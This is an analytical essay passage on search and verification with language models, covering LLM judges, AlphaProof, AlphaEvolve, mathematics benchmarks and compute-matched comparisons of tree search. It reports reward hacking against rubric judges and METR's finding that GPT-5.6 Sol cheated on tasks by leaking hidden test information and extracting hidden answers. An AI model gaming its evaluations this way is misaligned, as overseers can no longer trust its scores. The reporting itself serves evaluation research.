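The simplest way to score a language model's plans is to give the same model a different prompt, but its scores can be unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, CodeLlama-13B's success rate fell from 39% for its first answers to 10% when it revised its own programs and judged the revisions. It had copied the old programs and added explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the judge's scores because they shared words with the problem, but they also stopped the programs from running. Once the system rejected programs that would not run, the success rate rose to 42%.

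For tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice, developers now often use a rubric. This is a list of criteria in ordinary language, and an LLM marks each answer against it. A rubric makes a vague judgement more specific, but the marker is still fallible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides its score into three parts:

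judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's biases include a preference for long answers, flattery, and answers that contain claims about their own quality. Training a model against such a judge can raise its scores by teaching it to exploit these biases instead of improving its answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models fooled the judge by adding wordy self-evaluations. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites others in which models met the rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell. Proposed remedies include leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep optimising for the same rubric, and repairing the rubric before training begins.

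More careful checking can help considerably. *FineVerify* (2026) tested agents that search for information to answer difficult questions. Its method breaks each question into smaller ones and checks each candidate answer against the evidence for every part. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70% with 16, while methods that gave each answer a single overall score levelled off or improved slowly. This is good evidence that LLM judges can support a modest search, but it doesn't show what would happen with thousands of candidates, where even a low rate of false acceptances starts to matter.

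### Saying what counts as success

Even a search that evaluated plans perfectly would choose the wrong one if it were given the wrong goal. Hassabis conceded to Patel that goals are harder to state outside games, but said that they can usually be stated for scientific problems. He said a goal has to be general, but also specific enough to point the system in the right direction.

Finding a drug is a fair test of his reply. Suppose a laboratory wants a compound that blocks an enzyme that bacteria need to survive. The laboratory can state the goal as a number, such as how much of the compound is needed to halve the enzyme's activity, and measure that number in an experiment. But it can't test every candidate, so a search would rely on a learned predictor, which has all the problems described above.

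But here a laboratory tests the compounds the predictor selects. With the figures from the first example, the predictor would reduce 10,000 candidates to 298, of which 100 work. That 34% success rate is poor for a final answer but excellent for a list of experiments. The laboratory would also learn from the failures where the predictor goes wrong.

The number doesn't capture the whole goal, because a compound that blocks the enzyme can still poison the patient or break down before it reaches the infection. Chemists know many of these dangers and can add a test for each, although the later tests are slow and expensive. Hassabis's reply therefore holds up fairly well for this kind of science, where people can measure most of what they want and correct the goal as they learn. It is weaker for deciding which question is worth studying, because an experiment can't measure that in advance.

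Suppose someone asks an assistant to organise a friend's birthday dinner. Some requirements are easy to check: eight seats, a limit of £300, a vegetarian menu and a date when everyone is free. A search through thousands of plans might find a cheap restaurant an hour out of town with a table at five o'clock on a Tuesday. This plan meets every stated condition, but nobody would enjoy the dinner.

The host could add rules about travel and opening times, but the search would then look for the best plan under the new list, and that plan could still fail in ways the list doesn't cover. The host may not know that two guests have fallen out until seeing the seating plan. The assistant also sees the real result only once, after the dinner, so it can't try 298 versions and keep the best. It could show the host three plans and ask which one they prefer. The search would then have a reliable judge again,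 but the host only has the patience to compare a few plans.

Software seems closer to the laboratory example than to the dinner example, because a program can run the tests and return a clear score. But a capable system may find ways to get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

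METR counted an attempt as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

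| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The experiment did not test a separate tree search, but it is relevant because GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the scoring that the designers had missed, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest would also keep solutions that exploit such flaws. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so stating the goal more clearly may prevent some of the cheating.

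## What search achieves when answers can be checked exactly

A program that checks formal proofs rejects every invalid proof, however many a search produces, so false acceptances don't limit the search's success as they can with software tests, reward models or LLM judges. AlphaZero's method therefore has its best chance of working with a language model in formal mathematics.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user proves a theorem by entering short commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of goals still to be proved. When the list is empty, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

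Suppose the theorem is that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. One tactic defines p as the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Two goals remain. The first is that p is prime, which holds because a number's smallest factor above 1 is always prime. The second is that p is larger than n, since otherwise p would divide both n! and n! + 1, which is impossible.

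In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned this process into a one-player game.

| Part | In AlphaProof |
|---|---|
| State | The assumptions and remaining goals |
| Action | A tactic, written as text |
| World model | Lean, which carries out each tactic exactly |
| Policy | A network that suggests tactics |
| Value function | The same network's estimate of how many steps remain |
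| Verifier | Lean's kernel |

The network is a language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. It learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The search chooses branches with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero, and it converts the estimated number of remaining steps into a value Q:

Q = γ^(steps left − 1)

If γ is 0.9 (an invented figure), a goal one step from its proof has a Q of 1, and a goal 11 steps away has a Q of 0.35.

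The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof samples a few from the network, discards any that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state. When the search keeps returning to a state, AlphaProof samples more tactics there, which gives tactics that the network rarely produces more chances to appear in promising parts of the tree.

Proofs also split into goals that all have to be proved, as in the example about primes. AlphaProof then works on the goal that looks hardest. If one goal seems to need 12 steps and another seems to need 2, it starts with the 12-step goal, because the easy proof is useless if the hard one fails.

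DeepSeek gave up on tree search partly because its value model was hard to train. AlphaProof's value function has a much clearer training target, since Lean can confirm that a proof is complete and the program can then count the steps that were left at each point.

### How AlphaProof trains

People have written far too few problems in Lean to train such a system. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, many times each, producing around 80 million Lean statements. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time.

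AlphaProof can learn from a wrong translation by disproving it. For example, a translation that leaves out the condition that n is positive may be false when n is 0. During training, a scheduler randomly assigns the system to prove or disprove each statement. Proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts become training data, and the system discards failed attempts. The policy learns to predict the tactics in successful proofs, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns to predict how often the search visited each move.

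The trained network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Jones measured the same trade-off between training and search in Hex, but here the actions are written as text. Training took a lot of computation, about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is a day's work by one of Google's AI chips. The translations took about 100,000 more.

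For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains a second time after it sees the problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, for example by simplifying it, generalising it or proposing an intermediate result. It then writes variants of those variants, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof runs its whole training loop on these variants and the original problem.

The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

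| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With 360 times as much computation, search alone solved about 11 percentage points more of each set. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points, but used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. The table doesn't show what search would have achieved with that much computation.

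### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Its language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and an exact program works out what follows from them.

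Experts translated the other five problems into Lean by hand. The first problem asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down. Before AlphaProof could prove anything, it needed a candidate answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates for the problems of this type, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. "All whole numbers", for example, fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The right answer is the even whole numbers.

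A helpful variant of this problem might assume that α is a whole number, which makes the sum α × n(n + 1)/2. For n = 2, the sum is 3α, which is even only if α is even. This proves part of the original theorem and leaves the harder part, showing that α must be whole.

AlphaProof solved three of its five problems, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while the students had nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. The two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

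AlphaProof is strong evidence that AlphaZero's search and training loop can work when actions are pieces of text and the policy is a language model. It doesn't test the rest of the proposal, because Lean supplied an exact world model and an exact verifier.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that imitates natural selection.

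1. Select. The system picks some of the better programs from a population.
2. Change. An LLM reads them and writes modified versions.
3. Evaluate. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program and scores the result.
4. Keep. Working programs with high scores join the population, and the loop starts again.

If the task is to pack circles into a square, for instance, the evaluator can check that no circles overlap and return the sum of their radii.

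This is evolutionary search, not tree search. Each candidate is a complete program that the evaluator can score directly, so the system never has to predict the next state or judge an unfinished plan. It still needs to explore, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it balances a program's score against diversity, for example in length or complexity. A mediocre but unusual program can therefore be kept long enough for the LLM to improve it, much as AlphaZero's exploration bonus favors moves it has rarely tried.

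AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it with algebra. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Hassabis calls the result the system's own Move 37. The reduction is small, but it grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying it at five levels takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

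In 2025 Google DeepMind reported testing AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. An earlier system, FunSearch (2023), used a similar loop on one short function at a time and found new constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen with no three in a line. The method doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

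Even when an evaluator is exact, people still have to decide what it should measure. A circle-packing evaluator, for example, would be useless if it didn't check whether the circles overlap. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Often those details became clear only after the first results came in.

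### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, two language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad without writing their proofs in Lean. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points.

OpenAI's experimental model had no access to code, the internet or other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, and that three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI organised this test itself. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, not one trained specifically for the Olympiad, and credited the result to new reinforcement learning methods and more computation while solving the problems. OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American that they had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to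 hours, with surprisingly large gains.

The other gold went to an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded its work. Google said that Deep Think used "parallel thinking", which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Google had also trained the model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

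Hassabis wrote in 2026 that Deep Think had used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". That could mean a tree search with a learned value function, or several independent chains of thought that the model merges at the end. Google's description fits both, so the result is not clear evidence for tree search.

Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature* in November 2025, still described the Olympiad as out of reach for current LLMs, although two had already won gold medals. Those two didn't need experts to translate the problems by hand, and they finished within the students' time limit. But their finishing times don't show how much computation either company used, so these results don't establish that working in ordinary language took less computation.

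Researchers who still used Lean were also moving away from AlphaZero's approach, according to one participant in a July 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). He wrote that groups had previously run Monte Carlo tree search on translated problems, but were now teaching LLMs to write Lean code directly and check it as they went. This was his impression, though it agrees with what followed.

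### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems are hard, but they use a limited set of ideas. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, goes beyond them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write some of the problems, reports that AI systems solved 2% of FrontierMath's problems when it launched in December 2024. Within months they solved 10–25% of the first three tiers. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, with problems that a mathematician might give to a collaborator or an experienced postdoc.

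*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) reported 48% on Tier 4, the highest score at the time. The system is a harness around standard Gemini models. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with a mathematician and divides them among other agents, which search the literature, write proofs and programs, and review each other's work. Its proofs are informal, and it doesn't use AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve, though Zheng and colleagues say either could be added.

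One of their examples is a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around corners in a corridor. The agents look up earlier methods and design a way to prove an upper limit on the area. They then write a program that divides the possibilities into branches and rules out whole branches at a time, and run it on many machines. This program is a tree search, which the language model writes for this problem when it needs one. The system also keeps a record of failed approaches, which helps the agents and the mathematician choose what to try next.

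By September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Even so, the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems. FrontierMath grades a definite final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a high score is also little evidence that a model can produce a reliable proof.

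### OpenAI's research results

OpenAI's work on open problems in 2026 is a better test of proof. In February the company tried First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems that leading mathematicians had taken from their own research. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

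In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as one of the best-known questions in its field. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the system was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built to search through proof strategies.

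OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from an internal version of Astra. The blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Lean therefore checked arguments the model had already found, whereas AlphaProof gets Lean's response after every step and uses it to guide the search.

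The largest release came on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes it to an unreleased internal model, which also produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which a $1 million prize was offered in 2000. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

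If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI has not published the failures. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which gives an outside program little opportunity to manage a search tree. But OpenAI has disclosed too little about the model's training to rule out the use of search during training. The three-hour average excludes the most famous results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computation on the prize problems.

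### How much of it has been verified

About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

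OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. When a model builds on its own unchecked results, one mistake can spread through several related papers.

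A Lean proof rules out that kind of error, but only for the statement written in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's argument.

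Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain puzzles. It released the argument with a Lean version. Two of the three experts coordinating the review proposed the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another prize problem, while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. Outside experts cannot yet assess that claim.

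### Tasks without an exact checker

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested in mathematics because they see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as "the key to general intelligence". That makes it important to know whether skill at proof carries over to anything else.

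Search with the same exact checker doesn't work equally well across mathematics. After training on variants, AlphaProof solved 76% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Combinatorics was also the hardest of these subjects for the translator. In Hubert and colleagues' tests before the 2024 Olympiad, it translated 33% of combinatorics problems correctly, compared with 81% in algebra, so a shortage of good practice problems may explain part of the gap. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems rely on a fixed library of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

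OpenAI's Olympiad model is more encouraging, because nothing could check its ordinary-language proofs exactly. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training for that reason. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said that the same reinforcement learning system also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest after working for nearly ten hours. This shows the training method is useful in several fields, but not that practice in one improves performance in another. The contest also had exact scores, and a good mathematician can usually recognise a correct proof, but the OpenAI team told Scientific American that the tasks relevant to AGI would be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

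Measurements of finished models give only a hint of whether training on checkable mathematics helps with other tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, though competing models may simply have had more training in software. A proper test would take two copies of a model, train only one of them on checkable mathematics, and compare them on tasks that have no checker.

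The October manuscripts suggest that the model had made most progress on the part of a mathematician's job that a program can check, and much less on explaining the result to anyone else. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is clear or worth reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI garbage, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, according to a colleague. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

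## Whether tree search beats spending the same computation in other ways

Extra computation usually raises a model's score, whatever the method. AlphaProof solved more problems when it searched for longer, and taking a vote among 64 of R1's answers beat using a single answer, even though it involved no tree search. To show that tree search itself helps, an experiment has to compare it with another use of the same amount of computation.

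### Counting the cost

Suppose a program runs 50 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and adds four new children in each round. For every child, it calls the language model three times, to propose the action, predict the next state and score that state. The search therefore uses 50 × 4 × 3 = 600 calls. If a complete answer has eight steps and each step takes one call, the same 600 calls would produce 75 answers, which a much simpler program could rank or put to a vote.

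One search uses as much computation as some number of complete answers, and that number depends on the task. When each step is a line of reasoning, the next state is just the text so far plus the new line, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The search then takes 400 calls, enough to generate 50 complete answers.

Calls also differ in size. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose an approximate formula for the computation spent on one problem:

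computation ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V

P₁ is the number of parameters in the model that writes the steps, and T₁ is the number of tokens it processes. P₂ and T₂ are the same for the scorer, and V is the computation used by outside checks, such as running software tests. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens and a scorer with 70 billion parameters reads them all, the scorer uses 91% of the two models' computation. A comparison that counted only the computation used to write the tokens would understate the two models' total by a factor of 11.

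Wei and colleagues also want researchers to report how long a method takes. The 75 answers can run in parallel, but each round of a tree search depends on the rounds before it. If every call takes two seconds and the four children in a round run in parallel, the 50 rounds take five minutes, while the 75 answers take 16 seconds.

Reports of gains from tree search often don't account for this computation. According to Wei and colleagues, Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves results in mathematics and programming by 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. Writing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a search does, so the extra computation alone could account for much of that gain.

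### The alternatives to tree search

A majority vote returns the most common answer and needs no scorer. If the right answer turns up 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 15%, a vote among 75 answers will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time and the right one 20%, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that accuracy generally rises with the number of votes, and that voting has little risk of exploiting a faulty scorer.

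Best of N uses a scorer to rank N finished answers and returns the top one. It can return a right answer that appears only once, provided the scorer ranks it first. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a version that uses less computation by scoring answers while the model is still writing them and stopping the least promising ones early.

Beam search is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search and never returns to a branch it has dropped. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes a program that might hold 20 partial answers, keep the best five, and write four continuations of each to get back to 20. If writing each step takes one call and scoring it takes another, 600 calls are enough for about 37 partial answers at each of eight steps.

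A reasoning model can instead spend the whole budget on one long chain of thought and learn from its failed attempts along the way. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

An invented example shows when tree search can do better than generating complete answers. Suppose an answer is right only if all eight of its steps are sound, and errors are independent. The tree search generates 25 candidates for each step, 200 in all, and keeps one before continuing to the next step. Its judge picks a sound step 90% of the time. The alternative method generates 75 complete answers and applies an exact check at the end.

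| Chance that a step is sound | One complete answer | At least one of 75 answers | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07% | 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 43% |
| 70% | 6% | 99% | 43% |

The search does far better on the hardest problem because the model never has to get eight steps right in a row. On the easiest problem, the judge's mistakes lower accuracy more than the search raises it. A perfect judge would raise the last column to almost 100% in every row, and a search that could go back to earlier steps would do better than 43%.

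### Comparisons at similar budgets

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in an early experiment that tested Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics, using a learned scorer for each step. Beam search beat best of N when the computation budget was small, but lost its lead as the budget grew. It kept an advantage on fairly hard problems, but a larger budget made it worse on easy ones, apparently because it exploited the scorer's errors. A version that looked a few steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

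Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty, a result that *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) cites. However, they did not count the computation used to estimate difficulty.

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested a search much closer to AlphaZero's. The researchers trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K set) and on the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from *Tree of Thoughts*. They also trained a value network on correct and incorrect sampled solutions. Each action in the search was a sentence. The table compares AlphaZero's search with ReSCALE, their modified version.

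| Task and tokens used | AlphaZero's search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With the largest budget, AlphaZero's search did worse on GSM8K than it had with a tenth of the tokens. Its score also fell in the Game of 24, but that drop is small enough to be partly chance. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few actions. AlphaZero favours the most-visited action at the end, so a larger budget strengthened an early mistake instead of correcting it.

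ReSCALE changes how the search divides its budget at the root. With eight candidate sentences and 24 simulations, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the eight sentences one simulation, and drop the worse half.
2. Give each of the remaining four two simulations, and again drop half.
3. Give each of the last two four simulations, and choose the better one.

Every candidate therefore gets a fair trial, and every round costs eight simulations. The name for this procedure is sequential halving. It ranks the sentences by

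score = g + ln p + (50 + n) × v

where p is the language model's probability for the sentence, v is the search's estimate of its value, and n is the number of visits to the most-visited sentence. The random number g, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, gives less probable sentences a chance to enter the first round. The estimated value soon outweighs the model's first preference. When n is 4, a sentence with one-tenth the probability of its rival comes out ahead if its value is just 0.05 higher, because 54 × 0.05 is 2.7 and ln 10 is 2.3.

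In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7. The language model and the value network stayed the same, so the failure came from the search rule and not only from the models' errors.

The experiment also includes a fairly direct comparison with best of N. With 32 answers ranked by the same value network, Llama 2 scored 53.4% on GSM8K using 3,500 tokens and 54.1% in the Game of 24 using 2,500. Tree search with its smallest budget used fewer tokens and scored higher on both tasks, by about 20 points in the Game of 24. This is good evidence that tree search can beat sampling complete answers with the same computation when early mistakes in a puzzle are hard to recover from. But on GSM8K, ReSCALE gained only about three points from roughly ten times as many tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues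 did not report a majority vote, and Llama 2 had no training in long reasoning, so the results do not show what tree search would add to a current model.

### Wider or deeper

*Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a search on models that did have such training. The method is called AB-MCTS (Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search). Each node in the tree is a complete answer, and at each node the program decides whether to go wider, by asking for a new answer, or deeper, by asking the model to improve an existing one.

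To choose between writing a new answer and improving an old one, the program keeps a probability distribution over the score each option would produce. It draws one random value from each distribution and takes the option with the higher draw. Suppose the distribution is centered at about 0.3, give or take 0.2, for a new answer and about 0.5, give or take 0.1, for an improved one. The program will usually improve the old answer, but it will sometimes draw, for example, 0.55 for the new answer and 0.48 for the improved one, and so start afresh.

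Sakana AI tested AB-MCTS on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of Chollet's grid puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote Python programs for 120 puzzles, with up to 250 calls per puzzle, and the search scored programs on how well they reproduced the examples. Independent attempts found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles, and AB-MCTS found one for 27.5%. The gap became clear only after about 50 calls.

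Both methods had the same number of calls, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons, although a call that improves an earlier program must also process that program as input. The methods differed by about five puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 programs was correct. When Sakana AI added Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, the search found correct programs for over 30% of the puzzles. But the official test requires choosing two final answers, and when a simple rule chose them, the score was 19.2%, which means that more than a third of the solutions were lost.

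### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 also has a longer record of outside search programs and models working on the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two ordinary people solved each task. In the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computation, the best score was 24%, at $0.20 per task.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a three-step system that did much better by combining many answers from leading commercial models.

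1. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write up to 29 independent solutions. Some work from text, some from a picture of the grids, and some by writing a program.
2. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each read all the solutions and the reasoning behind them, and name the two most likely answers.
3. The program adds up their choices and submits the top two.

The system is a form of best of N with unusually thorough judges and no tree. On the public puzzles, Land compared the judges with a majority vote over the same solutions. The judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than the vote did, all with the right answer in the minority, and accounted for only 13% of the cost. On one grid, 12 solutions gave one wrong answer and eight gave another, and the judges picked the single solution that was right. They missed a correct solution on 17 other grids. In one of those, the examples showed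 water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that block it. The judges rejected the few solutions that accounted for the walls.

Land also found that asking models to refine their answers made the results worse, because the solutions became too similar. Sakana AI's search benefited from refinement, but it could also start a new answer at any point.

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced Land's official score of 72.9%, the highest at the time. The best single models had scored about 54%. Nine days later (9to5Google, 2026), Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6%. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says ARC Prize verified this result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later scores.

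| System | Date of result in 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 3 February | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | not listed |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | not listed |

Land submitted the elaborate search program on 15 December, so it ran on the models of 2025. The table misleadingly makes it look as if models overtook the program within days. Deep Think may also be doing something similar inside Google's product. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credited the December version's score of 45.1% to parallel reasoning that explored several hypotheses at once. The February version scored far above the 31.1% that The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep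 Think* gives for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but Google has not said how much of the gain came from parallel reasoning and how much from a better underlying model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case. Running without Deep Think, it beat Land's system for about one-fortieth of the price. *Gemini Takes the Lead* attributes the improvement mostly to a better model, because in another set of tests Gemini 3.1 Pro used about as many tokens as its predecessor and scored much higher. But prices are only a rough guide to computation, and failed calls inflated Land's bill. On the public puzzles, Land's system scored 76% and cost $19.69 per task.

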